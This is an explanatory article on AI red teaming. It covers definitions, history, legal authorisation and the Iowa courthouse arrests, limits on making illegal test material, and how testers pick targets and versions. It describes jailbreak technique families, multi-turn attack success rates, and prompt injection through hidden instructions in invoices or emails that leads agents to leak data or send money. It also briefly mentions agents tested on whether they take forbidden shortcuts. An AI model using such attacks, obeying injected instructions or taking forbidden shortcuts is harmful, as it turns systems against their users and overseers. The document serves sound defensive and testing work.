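# How AI red teaming works, and the ethical limits on testers who build harmful or deliberately malevolent systems

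## What red teaming is and how AI developers came to use it

AI red teaming means attacking an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. Zhang, Milton and colleagues report in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all use red teams. Testers try to get chatbots to give dangerous advice or produce abuse, and they look for ways to break into the surrounding software. Some also build harmful AI systems to study them or test defences against them, which raises ethical questions that ordinary software testing does not.

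### The three parts of the definition

A red team is a group that plays the adversary against an organisation or system, with the owner's authority, and reports what it finds. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar security definition, describing a red team as people "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation. They aim to improve its defences by showing what successful attacks do and what works against them. The defenders are called the blue team. Under NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, they work in realistic conditions, over a significant period and by set rules.

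A red team may use the same methods as a burglar, but it has the owner's permission. The value of its report depends on what the owner does with it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say an organisation should track each finding, rank it by risk, repair the fault and check that the repair has not caused a new one. They call red teaming without these steps "performative". They do not ask for every fault to be repaired, but an organisation that accepts a risk should do so knowingly.

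Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming, and many people use the two terms interchangeably. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) distinguishes them. It defines a penetration test as one in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. Its definition of red teaming covers any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose results are used to improve defence. At a bank, a penetration tester might spend a week on the login page of the online service. A red team trying to move money out of the bank might instead telephone the help desk, posing as an employee who has lost a password.

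An audit compares an organisation or product with an existing written standard, such as a law or a company policy, and the auditor usually does not need to pretend to be anyone else. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Its scores allow AI products to be compared, but it can detect only the faults its designers thought of. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) finds human testers most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI product that can hold a spoken conversation, found cases in which it began, unprompted, to imitate the user's voice. Once people have found such a fault, the developer can write an automatic test for it and run that test on every later version.

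### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military games. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s companies began hiring groups of experts, often called "tiger teams", to test their security.

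After the attacks of 11 September 2001, red teaming also came to mean challenging an institution's own assumptions, whether or not anyone played an enemy. The official inquiry blamed the intelligence agencies for failing to connect evidence they already had, and the government wanted people inside its own institutions whose job was to disagree. The Central Intelligence Agency set up a unit called Red Cell, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers how to challenge the assumptions in a plan. Both meanings are still in use, and much of the current disagreement about AI red teaming arises because people have different ones in mind.

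AI developers took up red teaming because they could not foresee what people would do with general-purpose products. Some products had already failed in public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, had denied the Holocaust. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Testers of the DALL-E systems found a class of indirect requests that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what they describe as the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

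As the targets of red teaming changed, so did the people who do it. Zhang and colleagues write that today's testers include contracted experts, permanent staff, volunteers, ordinary users and crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online). Some look for security bugs, while others provoke chatbots into racist or sexist output so that developers can prevent it.

### What the testers are attacking

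A model is the part of an AI system that uses patterns learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A large language model does this with text. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, store what it has learned and determine how it responds. Because weights are an ordinary computer file, anyone who obtains a copy and has suitable hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's knowledge.

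Developers first train a model on a vast amount of general material and then adjust it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, people or software score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use both methods to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse certain requests. The same methods can also be used to undo this training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals as a separate type of attack.

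A model's safeguards include refusal training, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use the product. They are meant to keep a released model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give such help despite its safeguards.

Most people use an AI model as part of a system, which Ahmad and colleagues define as one or more models together with data, hardware, software and an interface. A growing number of these systems are agents. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) defines an agent as any program that relies on a large language model for complex tasks requiring planning and outside tools. An agent might read a person's email, book travel or write and run computer code.

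Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. The attack hardly matters to a chatbot with no access to outside data or tools. It works because the model receives its user's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and may obey the email. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" for a wider class of attacks.) Because an agent can act, careful testers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside.

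### The official definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave AI red teaming its first prominent definition in US policy. The order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023). It adds that testers often collaborate with AI developers and work in a controlled environment. Under this definition, dedicated red teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

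This definition is looser than the security one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the testing need not concern security or involve an adversary. The wording says only that collaboration happens "often", and it doesn't mention the owner's permission or any duty to act on the results. A developer that had employees ask its chatbot a prepared list of awkward questions could fairly claim to have met the definition.

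President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (The White House, 2025), but some of its wording remains in technical guidance. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still includes the first sentence of the 2023 definition, taken from a NIST publication on secure software development. Two months after the rescission, Vassilev and colleagues kept the definition's structured search for flaws, "often adopting adversarial methods", but dropped its references to a controlled environment and to developers. They describe their document as voluntary guidance without the force of law.

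Another federal body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines red teaming differently. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats the practice as third-party safety and security evaluation, and as one branch of the testing that software engineers have done for decades. Taken literally, that excludes the red teams that AI companies staff with their own employees. In June 2026, Trump signed a newer order on advanced AI that asks companies to submit to voluntary government review before release. The summary of the order in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions no new definition of red teaming. The official definitions that remain are therefore advisory, and they differ on who may do the testing.

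### The dispute over the name

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole undertaking, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in models already built. They want red teams to examine both the model and the whole life of the system, which they divide into inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might use the product to do harm. The team would include engineers, lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used.

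The historical half of this argument is weaker than the practical half. By the argument's own chronology, Prussian officers and RAND analysts were simulating an enemy long before Fort Leavenworth taught anyone to question a plan, so the narrower, adversarial meaning has at least as good a claim to be the original. Many organisations also already call it risk management when a team asks whether a product should exist, and the team can ask that without playing an enemy. The practical half is stronger because real attackers do not confine themselves to the model. The same model can be fairly safe in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's payroll. Prompt injection, for example, depends on which emails an agent reads and which tools it can use, and a test of the model alone would miss most of that.

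People who do red teaming also disagree about what it includes. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work was red teaming or close to it. Testers at outsourcing firms said they simulated hackers to find faults in networks and systems. One tester inside a technology company said he was there to evaluate both the systems and their users, including how they reacted and defended themselves. Five others stressed preventing harmful content, and one of them compared the work to moderating internet posts. At a social media company, four people did the job, each watching for an assigned set of keywords.

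The roles of red teams, which attack a system, and blue teams, which defend it, had also come to overlap. Several interviewees attacked a system and then recommended the repairs. That may speed up the repairs, but it also means that testers judge their own remedies. One tester recalled that managers, furious at his team's success, ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the blue team to win.

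Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the study shows that these differences exist but not how common each view is. Even so, a reader learns little from the words "red team" on a report, which may refer to an attack on a company's whole network or to a few people with a list of forbidden words. A reader learns much more from the scope of the test, meaning which systems and people the owner authorised the testers to target and what actions they could take.

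A red team that imitates an enemy will sometimes want to make what an enemy would make, such as malicious software or an AI system trained to do harm. Owners can consent to attacks on their own property, but it is less clear whether that consent covers making something dangerous that might injure somebody else. David Wood, who had seen informal red teams at work in the mobile computing industry, discussed this problem in a February 2024 post on his blog, dw2, titled *How careful do AI safety red teams need to be?* He had come across the phrase "malevolent by design" in a book by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and he first thought everyone would agree that nobody should create such AI. He was no longer sure once he considered red teams, whose test software might escape and do real damage. He asked whether AI developers should use red teams before release, but only as a warm-up to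 the harder question of what limits apply to what testers may make if they must imitate enemies.

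## What must be agreed and what the law allows before a test starts

Much of what a red team does is a crime without permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as Raywood explains in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to reach a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence does not require damage or a bad motive. Testers therefore need permission from someone entitled to give it. They record it in their rules of engagement, the written agreement on what they may attack and how, when they must stop and whom they must tell.

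### The rules of engagement

Suppose a bank has built an AI agent to answer customers' messages and move money between accounts. The agent uses a large language model that the bank rents from an AI company, and runs on a cloud provider's computers. The bank hires a red team to find out whether a fraudster could trick the agent into paying the wrong person.

The agreement should name the person who authorises the test and state where their authority comes from. The manager in charge of the agent may control its software but have no power over the payments system or the bank's contracts with suppliers. A careful red team asks an executive responsible for everything on the target list to sign, and has a lawyer check that the bank owns or controls each item.

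The scope should list exact account numbers, network addresses and software versions. A phrase like "the customer service agent" can leave unclear whether testers may also attack the customer records, payment software and email connected to the agent. The scope should also name what is out of bounds. If the red team uses its own AI agents to carry out attacks, their instructions need the same limits.

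The agreement should be equally precise about which methods testers may use. The bank might let testers hide instructions in messages the agent reads but forbid them to send thousands of messages an hour, which could slow the service for real customers. It should also settle whether testers may fine-tune a copy of the model and whether they may deceive the bank's staff, whose consent is a separate matter.

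A successful attack often exposes private data, so the rules should state what testers may copy, where they keep it, who sees it and when they delete it. One record with the name blacked out usually proves a fault as well as the whole database would. Testers also need a record of their own actions, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, advises them to take brief, clear notes throughout.

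Stop conditions are events that require the testers to halt at once. At the bank, they would include any movement of real money, the appearance of a real customer's details, any action by the agent on a system outside the scope, and signs that a genuine attacker has already broken in. The agreement should also name the person who can restart the test.

Each side must have at least one emergency contact who can be reached whenever testing is under way, even if that is outside office hours. The bank's contact should be able to switch off the agent and confirm to the police or a supplier that the test is genuine.

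The bank's scope might include these three entries:

| Action | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hide instructions in messages to make the agent move play money between test accounts | Permitted | The bank created the accounts and keeps them in a sandbox, away from the real payments system |
| Move money out of a real customer's account, even if the testers return it at once | Forbidden | The money belongs to a customer who has agreed to nothing |
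| Use a jailbreak on the rented model to see what else the agent will do | Doubtful | The AI company owns the model, and its terms may forbid the attack |

A doubtful entry should count as forbidden until the AI company agrees to it in writing. Otherwise, a tester has to interpret somebody else's contract during an attack.

### People for whom the owner cannot consent

The bank can accept risks to its own property, but not to its suppliers' property. A contract to use a model does not necessarily include a right to attack it, and the cloud provider's machines may also hold other companies' data. The red team can solve this by getting written permission from each supplier whose systems it will attack.

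Customers are harder to ask because there may be millions of them. Their conversations may contain health problems, debts and family quarrels, and data-protection law in Britain and the European Union gives them rights that the bank cannot sign away. The bank may have a lawful reason to use some of their data for security work, but that does not let it put their savings at risk. Using invented customers avoids most of these problems but makes the test less realistic, since real people write messages that no tester would think of.

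Bystanders may have no connection with the bank. A misdirected payment might land in the account of a stranger, who might spend it. sarajayneterp, writing for AI Village, a community of people who hack AI systems, notes that security operations sometimes hurt targets, the testers' own team or "people you don't even know". Because testers can't ask unknown people for permission, they have to design the test so that it can't affect bystanders.

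### What unclear authority cost in Iowa

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired Coalfire to test the security of its computers and buildings. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, did the physical testing. In *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they recall that the client authorised tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The rules of engagement allowed lockpicking and other physical attacks that did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, a summary of a news report. The testers write that a state trooper met them at the judicial branch's own building, verified their authorisation and let them continue.

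After midnight on 11 September, the two testers entered the Dallas County Courthouse, set off the alarm and waited for the police. Six officers verified their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go, but then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. The testers' lawyer writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that the sheriff spent less than a minute with the two men before deciding to jail them. They spent about 20 hours in jail and faced felony charges.

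Court administrators said they had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building", as the Associated Press (2019) reported that September. The courts hired an outside law firm to investigate. Its report, which the Associated Press summarised in October, described ambiguous contracts and poor supervision but found no deception by the administrators or Coalfire. The investigators thought the greatest problem was that neither had considered the counties, which provide security for their courthouses. The state courts appeared to have authority over security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether they also had it in the rest of the building.

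So the testers had written permission from a client that may have had no authority to let them in. The plan to keep the test secret from law enforcement added to the problem. Diaz writes that secrecy was meant to keep the assessment valid, and guards do behave differently when they expect a break-in. But the client could have told one senior person in each county and asked that person to tell no one else. The bank has the same problem with its AI supplier, whose security staff might mistake the test for a crime and cut off the service.

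On the day the investigators reported, Iowa's chief justice banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. He also required every testing contract to have legal review and the court administrator's personal approval, with input from sheriffs and building security. Prosecutors reduced the charges against the men to trespass, and Security Boulevard's *Exculpated* (January 2020) reported that they were clear of all charges. They sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026 they settled for $600,000, more than six years after the arrest.

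Most of the detail about that night comes from the testers and their lawyer, who had strong reason to present the arrest as indefensible. The settlement also ended the lawsuit without a ruling on whether the state could authorise entry to a county building. The consequences of the confusion are clearer. Two people with a signed agreement went to jail, the county paid a large sum, and according to De Mercurio and Wynn, Iowa later restricted the kind of testing that had exposed the weaknesses.

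### Researchers whom nobody has hired

Academics, journalists and hobbyists also test AI products, often without telling the developer. They have no rules of engagement, so their legal position depends on computer-misuse law and on the terms of service that every user accepts.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The Act does not define authorisation, which a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains about in Bradbury's *Hacking the CFAA*. Two later developments have reduced the legal risk to researchers. According to Bradbury, the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* ruled out CFAA prosecutions of people who have only broken a website's terms of service. On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department advised its prosecutors not to charge people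 for good-faith security research. Good faith means accessing a computer to test, investigate or correct security flaws without harming anyone, and using the findings primarily to make the device more secure.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the statute. A later administration could withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, while much AI red teaming looks for other problems. The US government's 2023 definition of red teaming included discriminatory outputs, so it would cover a researcher who bypasses a chatbot's filters to see whether it gives racist hiring advice. The policy might not, because that work is less clearly security testing.

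Copyright law has a similar gap. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI research, though it indicated that some common red-teaming techniques probably did not violate the section anyway. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the section probably still prohibits researchers from breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security. It adds that both the Copyright Office and the Justice Department had confirmed the gap in protection.

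A company can close a researcher's account even when no prosecutor is interested. In VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, Reid Southen, who investigated the image generator Midjourney, said the company had banned him three times, costing him nearly $300. He said the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting his results. A researcher who may lose access at any moment cannot plan a long study, and one who depends on a company's tools for other work may decide not to publish.

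*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Southen and colleagues, March 2024) proposes that major developers commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action against public-interest safety research. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and the two may type exactly the same request, but Longpre and colleagues believe that better protection need not make misuse worse. In an interview with VentureBeat, Longpre framed the issue as the rights of researchers who can prove that they are doing no harm. That would put the burden of proof on the researcher, which seems right for dangerous requests but heavy for someone checking a chatbot for political bias.

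A company's promise also binds only that company, so it cannot stop a prosecutor, or a third party whose data the researcher exposes, from taking legal action. Some developers have since invited outsiders to attack particular safeguards. For example, Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards to approved applicants who could find powerful jailbreaks. The company chooses both the testers and the faults they look for, so these programmes are much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

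Legislators in some countries have gone further. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a 2025 Portuguese law that protects good-faith security work, in some cases even without explicit permission. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful acts such as installing malicious software, and delete any data within ten days of the repair. These conditions resemble rules of engagement for researchers who have no client. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants similar protection in Britain, lists Portugal among eight places that already protect researchers. The list also includes the United States, although the main protection there is a policy on prosecutions rather than a law.

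The British government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act. Campaigners want a defence for work in the public interest, and they fear that the government's version will be too narrow. Meanwhile, researchers rely on the goodwill of prosecutors. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform limited protections* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. The officer may have been right, but few employers would want to rely on that assurance.

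### Material that testers may not make or hold

A contract or a company's safe harbour does not protect testers when the material they produce is illegal. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case. British law prohibits making, possessing or distributing it, even if it is AI-generated. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture and gets one may have committed the crime the test was meant to prevent. In its *Delegated powers memorandum*, the Home Office (2025) acknowledged that current law blocks companies from testing for this material or exposes them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but this requirement does not by itself make the images lawful.

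The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes some models illegal too. Under section 72, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a thing designed for creating child sexual abuse images can face up to five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service or electronic information, so the term appears to cover a model's weights. A red team that fine-tuned an image model to see whether it could produce such images might commit the offence before generating any.

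According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section itself contains no exemption for them. It provides defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company might rely on the crime-prevention defence, but it would have to prove its case after prosecutors had charged it. The offence was not yet in force in July 2026.

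A separate part of the Act lets the government protect testers in advance by making regulations, which Parliament must approve, that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant crimes. Ministers can then authorise organisations, attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. Individual authorisations do not go before Parliament, because the Home Office regards choosing testers and setting their conditions as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the power would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children.

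The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not protect a tester until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. An offender would find this arrangement harder to use as an excuse than a general research exemption. But it lets the government decide who may look for faults, and a small company or university may struggle with the fees and conditions.

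The law is less clear in the United States. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) points to constitutional limits on prosecutions over computer-generated images. One federal statute, section 1466A, avoids a constitutional problem by covering only material that is also legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* (CSAM means child sexual abuse material). Federal prosecutors have used the statute against a man accused of generating obscene images of fictional children with the image model Stable Diffusion. A tester can hardly know in advance whether an image will be illegal.

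Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that the exemption does not protect testers from stricter federal law. The same limit would apply to the good-faith safe harbour that OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures to create. Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while their adversaries do not. Newser reported that in early 2026 she urged Congress to pass a national safe harbour for responsible testing.

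Legal risk may extend beyond the tester. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk for providing a generative model. The risk may depend on the kind of image, the model's intended purpose and the provider's moderation policies. A laboratory that lends an unfiltered image model to outside testers therefore needs its own legal advice.

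Testers without authorisation have to use substitutes. Indicator tells them never to generate a nude image of an identifiable person without consent, and to use synthetic images or pictures of objects to test whether a tool can make one. Substitutes can expose a missing filter, but they cannot prove that a filter will stop the material they stand in for. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders only within legal limits, and recommends protocols for reporting what they find.

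Judging a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires knowing secrets. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about weapon design and the production of weapons material. The government holds that such information can be secret from the moment it is created, even by someone who has never seen an official file. A company's own testers may therefore be unable to check an answer lawfully, and officials who know whether it is correct cannot tell them. The solution is to have people with security clearances test the model. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began working with Anthropic to test its Claude models. It later gave the company a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use without access to the secrets behind them.

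Biological and chemical tests mostly produce text, while the strictest controls apply to physical materials. US laboratories must register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the most dangerous chemicals only in small quantities for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A developer can usually hire specialists to judge whether a model's instructions would work, without anyone making the substance. For laboratory evidence, it can pay a suitably licensed laboratory to have volunteers try comparable procedures on harmless organisms. But under US export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it, even if they are in the same room, so the rules of engagement should name everyone who may read the results.

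## How testers attack an AI system

After both sides sign the rules of engagement, the red team decides whom to imitate, which version of the system to attack and who will do the work. These choices limit what the test can find. Testers who play fraudsters may never learn how the bank's agent treats a customer in distress, and if they see only the finished product, they cannot tell what the underlying model would do without filters.

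### Whom to imitate

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team works. It advises testers to start with the harm that would matter most, then work out who could cause it. The harm depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model can do far more damage when a hospital uses it to summarise patient records than when a novelist uses it for help with writing.

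The worst likely harm to the bank is theft, so its red team should first imitate a criminal, who will keep trying only while the expected takings exceed the cost. Imitating a curious user takes only one person with a free afternoon and some tricks from internet forums. A hostile state can employ specialists for months, so imitating one is expensive, but this makes sense if the system could help somebody build a weapon or shut down a power grid. An insider already has a password and knows the system, so testers playing one can skip the outer defences and check how much damage a single employee could do.

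Testers sometimes treat the model as the adversary. They give an agent an ordinary task, leave a forbidden shortcut available and watch whether the agent takes it. These tests matter most for agents with wide permissions, which could do harm without anyone tricking them.

Microsoft's testers also imitate people with no bad intentions. They have posed as users who had lost a relative or who spoke of harming themselves. They have asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their sex, and sent each request 50 times to see whether it drew men or women. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user runs into it than when an attacker extracts it. They add that most AI safety researchers assume hostile intent and so overlook these accidents.

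Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, for every area of testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" If a team cannot answer this for a planned attack, it should probably spend the time on another.

### Which version to attack

OpenAI can give its outside testers a model at several stages of development. Ahmad and colleagues set out what each stage is good for:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
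|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do before the developer restricts it | Its full ability, because an unfinished model is harder to use, and the safety of the eventual product |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether refusal training works | The protection that the rest of the system will add |
| Unreleased, with safeguards on both model and system | Whether the filters and the model work together | How well the company detects misuse and responds to it |
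| Released product | How the whole system behaves for its customers | The chance to find faults before users do |

Some testers also receive the model's weights. They can then fine-tune the model or study the calculations inside it, which customers usually cannot do. This access makes sense when real attackers could have it too, because the developer publishes the weights or a state might steal them. For a product available only through a website, testers with the weights may waste effort on attacks that no customer could carry out. Sharing the weights also creates another copy that somebody could lose.

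### Testing safeguards and testing dangerous abilities

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get forbidden help out of a model, while a dangerous-capability test measures how good that help would be. The two tests need different versions of the model because a refusal doesn't reveal what the model can do. A model that declines to plan a cyberattack might be able to plan an excellent one or none at all.

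Capability testers therefore remove the safeguards, often by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. They give the model a hard task, such as breaking into a practice network, and the tools and time that a determined attacker would have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to somebody with less than a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

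A developer can use these results to judge how much depends on its safeguards. Small models often have only basic knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers may not need to check them for that danger. A highly capable model needs both a capability test, which measures how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed, and a safeguard test, which measures how easily an attacker could make them fail.

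### Who should do the testing

A company's own staff can start testing early and see trade secrets that the company would not show to outsiders. But they tend to share the designers' assumptions, and they depend on managers who may not want bad news, like those in China who called off a successful attack.

Outside experts bring independence and specialist knowledge. For OpenAI's o1 models, scientists judged how well the models could write procedures for biological experiments. Software can grade simple outputs such as hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they needed specialists. Outside testing is slow and costly, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They also expect the work to get harder because testers need expertise to judge expert-level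 answers.

Test results can also depend on language and culture. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It had done the final stage of training only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This may not hold for languages with much less training text, and a translated test can miss insults that only a local would recognise.

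Crowdworkers and members of the public can produce far more attacks than a small group of experts. But their employer usually knows less about their skills and has to protect them from the abusive material they may read.

### An early experiment with crowdworkers

In 2022 Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks.

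The researchers compared three sizes of model, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). At each size they tested four designs:

- a plain language model, shown one example conversation so that it would act as an assistant
- the same model shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 replies, of which the worker saw only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
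- a model trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that the scoring model rated highly

Workers did not know which model they were attacking. The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the others. Choosing from 16 replies gave the best protection at every size, though often because the model avoided the question. The 14 good examples did not make the model significantly harder to attack than the plain one. Such examples had seemed to work well in the team's earlier tests, but those tests used fixed questions and missed a weakness that people found by improvising.

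About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection is less varied than you might expect from its size. The scoring model was also trained on the workers' attacks on the design with 14 examples. The two designs that relied on that model were therefore in effect trained against this type of attacker, and might have done worse against people who used different methods.

### Attacks in a single request

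A released model has been trained to follow instructions but to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak exploits the conflict between the two. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sorted 67 common techniques by what each contributes. Some place the harmful request in a setting where answering looks normal, such as a work of fiction. Others add pressure, such as by falsely claiming authority. Others encode the request or put it in a picture, because refusal training covered that form less thoroughly or a filter cannot read it. Others use follow-up messages to request more detail once the model has answered. Attackers usually combine several of these techniques.

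A more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. It can decode text that a small model can't, and it follows instructions better, including an attacker's. When Microsoft tested a model that accepts text and images, the model usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the instructions were in an image.

Testers who have the model's weights can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for an input that produces a forbidden answer. Much academic research has concentrated on these methods, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often worked as well or better, cost less and needed no special access. They recommend trying simple methods first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

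### Attacks over a long conversation

An attacker can also spread a request over many messages, each of which looks harmless on its own. The model's input for each reply includes its earlier answers, so a small concession can lead to a larger one. A filter that checks messages one at a time may not block any of them.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested recent commercial models with single requests and with long conversations, and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% with single requests to 24.68% with long conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. The rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose less, from between 2% and 4% to between 11% and 16%.

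These figures come from Cisco's *proprietary problems*, which covers 15 models and suggests manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro would need a review but the Claude models would not. Cisco has a commercial reason to present models as unsafe, so the exact rates deserve some caution. But the rise appears in models from three competing companies, and a developer that publishes only its single-request rate probably makes its model look safer than it is.

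### Prompt injection against agents

A fraudster could use prompt injection against the bank by hiding instructions in an invoice for an agent to read. An agent that only summarises documents might then show an employee a false link, while one that can make payments might send money.

Testers often combine prompt injection with other steps. In one Microsoft operation, they used it to discover an application's internal functions and then to make the application write a script that called those functions. The script extracted private user data.

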